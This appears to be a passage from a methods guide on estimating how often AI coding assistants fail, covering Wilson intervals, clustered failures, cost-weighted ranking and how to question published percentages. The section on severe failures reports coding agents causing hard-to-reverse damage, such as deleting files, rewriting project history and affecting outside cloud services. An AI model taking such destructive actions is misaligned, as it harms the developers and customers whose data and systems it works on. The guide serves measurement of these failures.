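A percentage calculated from one sample would differ somewhat in another sample. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation is likely to be. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The Wilson interval works well for percentages, including small ones. For *k* cases out of *n*, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

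(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Tufano and colleagues found non-existing functions or attributes in 15 of 230 fixes, so *p* is 0.0652. The formula becomes (0.0736 ± 0.0330) / 1.0167, which gives an interval of about 4.0% to 10.5%. In Python, SciPy can do the calculation:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

result = binomtest(k=15, n=230)
print(result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson"))
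```

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 3.3% to 9.7%. It works badly for small samples and for percentages near 0 or 100. If researchers found no cases in 230 fixes, this formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the failure were impossible, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested both formulas on simulated data and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. In samples of 100, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

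An interval can also help with comparisons. A 95% interval for the gap between the fixes and the chat exchanges (10.4%) runs from about −0.4 to 8.1 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

Confidence intervals cover only this kind of sampling error. The interval of 4.0% to 10.5% doesn't allow for developers who fixed an invented function without mentioning AI, or for labelling mistakes.

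### Failures that come in clusters

The Wilson interval also assumes that the cases are independent, but coding failures often aren't. If a project's documentation describes a function that no longer exists, an assistant may call it in ten different changes. Researchers learn less from those ten failures than from ten failures in ten different projects.

Tang and colleagues found that the same kind of failure tended to recur in neighbouring sessions of the same project. Among pairs of consecutive sessions that both had a failure, a malformed command or tool call was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if the first had one. Faulty code was 1.6 times as likely as usual if the first session also had faulty code.

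A common way to allow for this is to reduce the sample size. If each project supplies *m* cases, and *ρ* measures how alike cases from the same project are on a scale from 0 to 1, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

As an invented example, suppose the 230 fixes came from 46 projects with five fixes each, and *ρ* was 0.3. The effective sample size would be 230 / 2.2, or about 105, and the interval would widen from 4.0%–10.5% to about 3.2%–13%.

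Real projects supply different numbers of cases, so researchers often use a cluster bootstrap instead. They draw whole projects at random, sometimes picking the same one more than once, and recalculate the percentage. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers, and also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each repetition to account for labelling mistakes.

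These methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for clustering gave unreliable intervals when samples were small. A company with 10,000 sessions from three projects has plenty of evidence about those projects but little about how an assistant would do on a fourth.

### Frequency and cost

A team deciding what to fix first should multiply the frequency of each type of failure by its average cost. The next table uses invented numbers.

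| Failure type | Failures per 1,000 sessions | Average hours lost | Hours lost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting mistake | 120 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Logic error | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Deleted data | 0.2 | 250 | 50 |

Formatting mistakes are by far the most common type but cost the least overall. Deleted data is the rarest and costs the most.

The figure for deleted data is also the least certain. If the team had seen one such incident in 5,000 sessions, the Wilson interval for its frequency would correspond to a loss of 9 to 280 hours per 1,000 sessions. The average time lost per incident is uncertain too, because it comes from a single case. Hours are also a poor measure of harm such as a leak of customers' data. It therefore makes sense to list severe failures separately as well as in the ranking.

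Random sampling is a slow way to find severe failures. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred in 11 of 16,118 episodes in Tang and colleagues' logs. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 4,400 randomly chosen episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The team should search for these failures directly. It can look through all its logs for commands that delete files, rewrite a project's history or change a database, and check when someone had to restore a backup. Checking the code alone isn't enough, because five of the 11 cases that Tang and colleagues found affected outside systems, such as cloud services.

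A search like this gives a minimum number of severe failures. The team shouldn't add the failures it finds this way to the random sample when it calculates each type's share, because the type it searched hardest for would then look too common.

### Questions to ask of a published percentage

Readers can check many published figures in a few minutes. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports that 56% of a coding agent's failures were "iterative refinement failures", in which the agent used all its allowed attempts without making progress.

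| Question | Answer for the 56% |
|---|---|
| What is it a percentage of? | 18 of 32 failures. The agent made 87 runs, so this happened in 21% of runs. |
| How much could chance change it? | The Wilson interval is 39% to 72%, and wider if several runs used the same task. |
| Did the method create some of the failures? | Probably. Joshi deliberately limited some runs to one or two attempts. |
| Which failures could the study not find? | The tasks were short programming exercises, so it could not show how an agent handles a large project or changing instructions. |
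| Which tool was it, and when? | An agent built on GPT-4, which is now very old. |
| How accurate were the labels? | A model's labels were correct for 26 of the 32 failures, or 81% (the paper gives 82.1%). |
| Could a failure have several labels? | No. Joshi notes that a run with several problems sometimes got only the main one. |
| Do the paper's own numbers agree? | Not entirely. The text says 43.8% were planning failures, but the table lists only one (3%). The 43.8% matches all 14 failures outside the largest category. |
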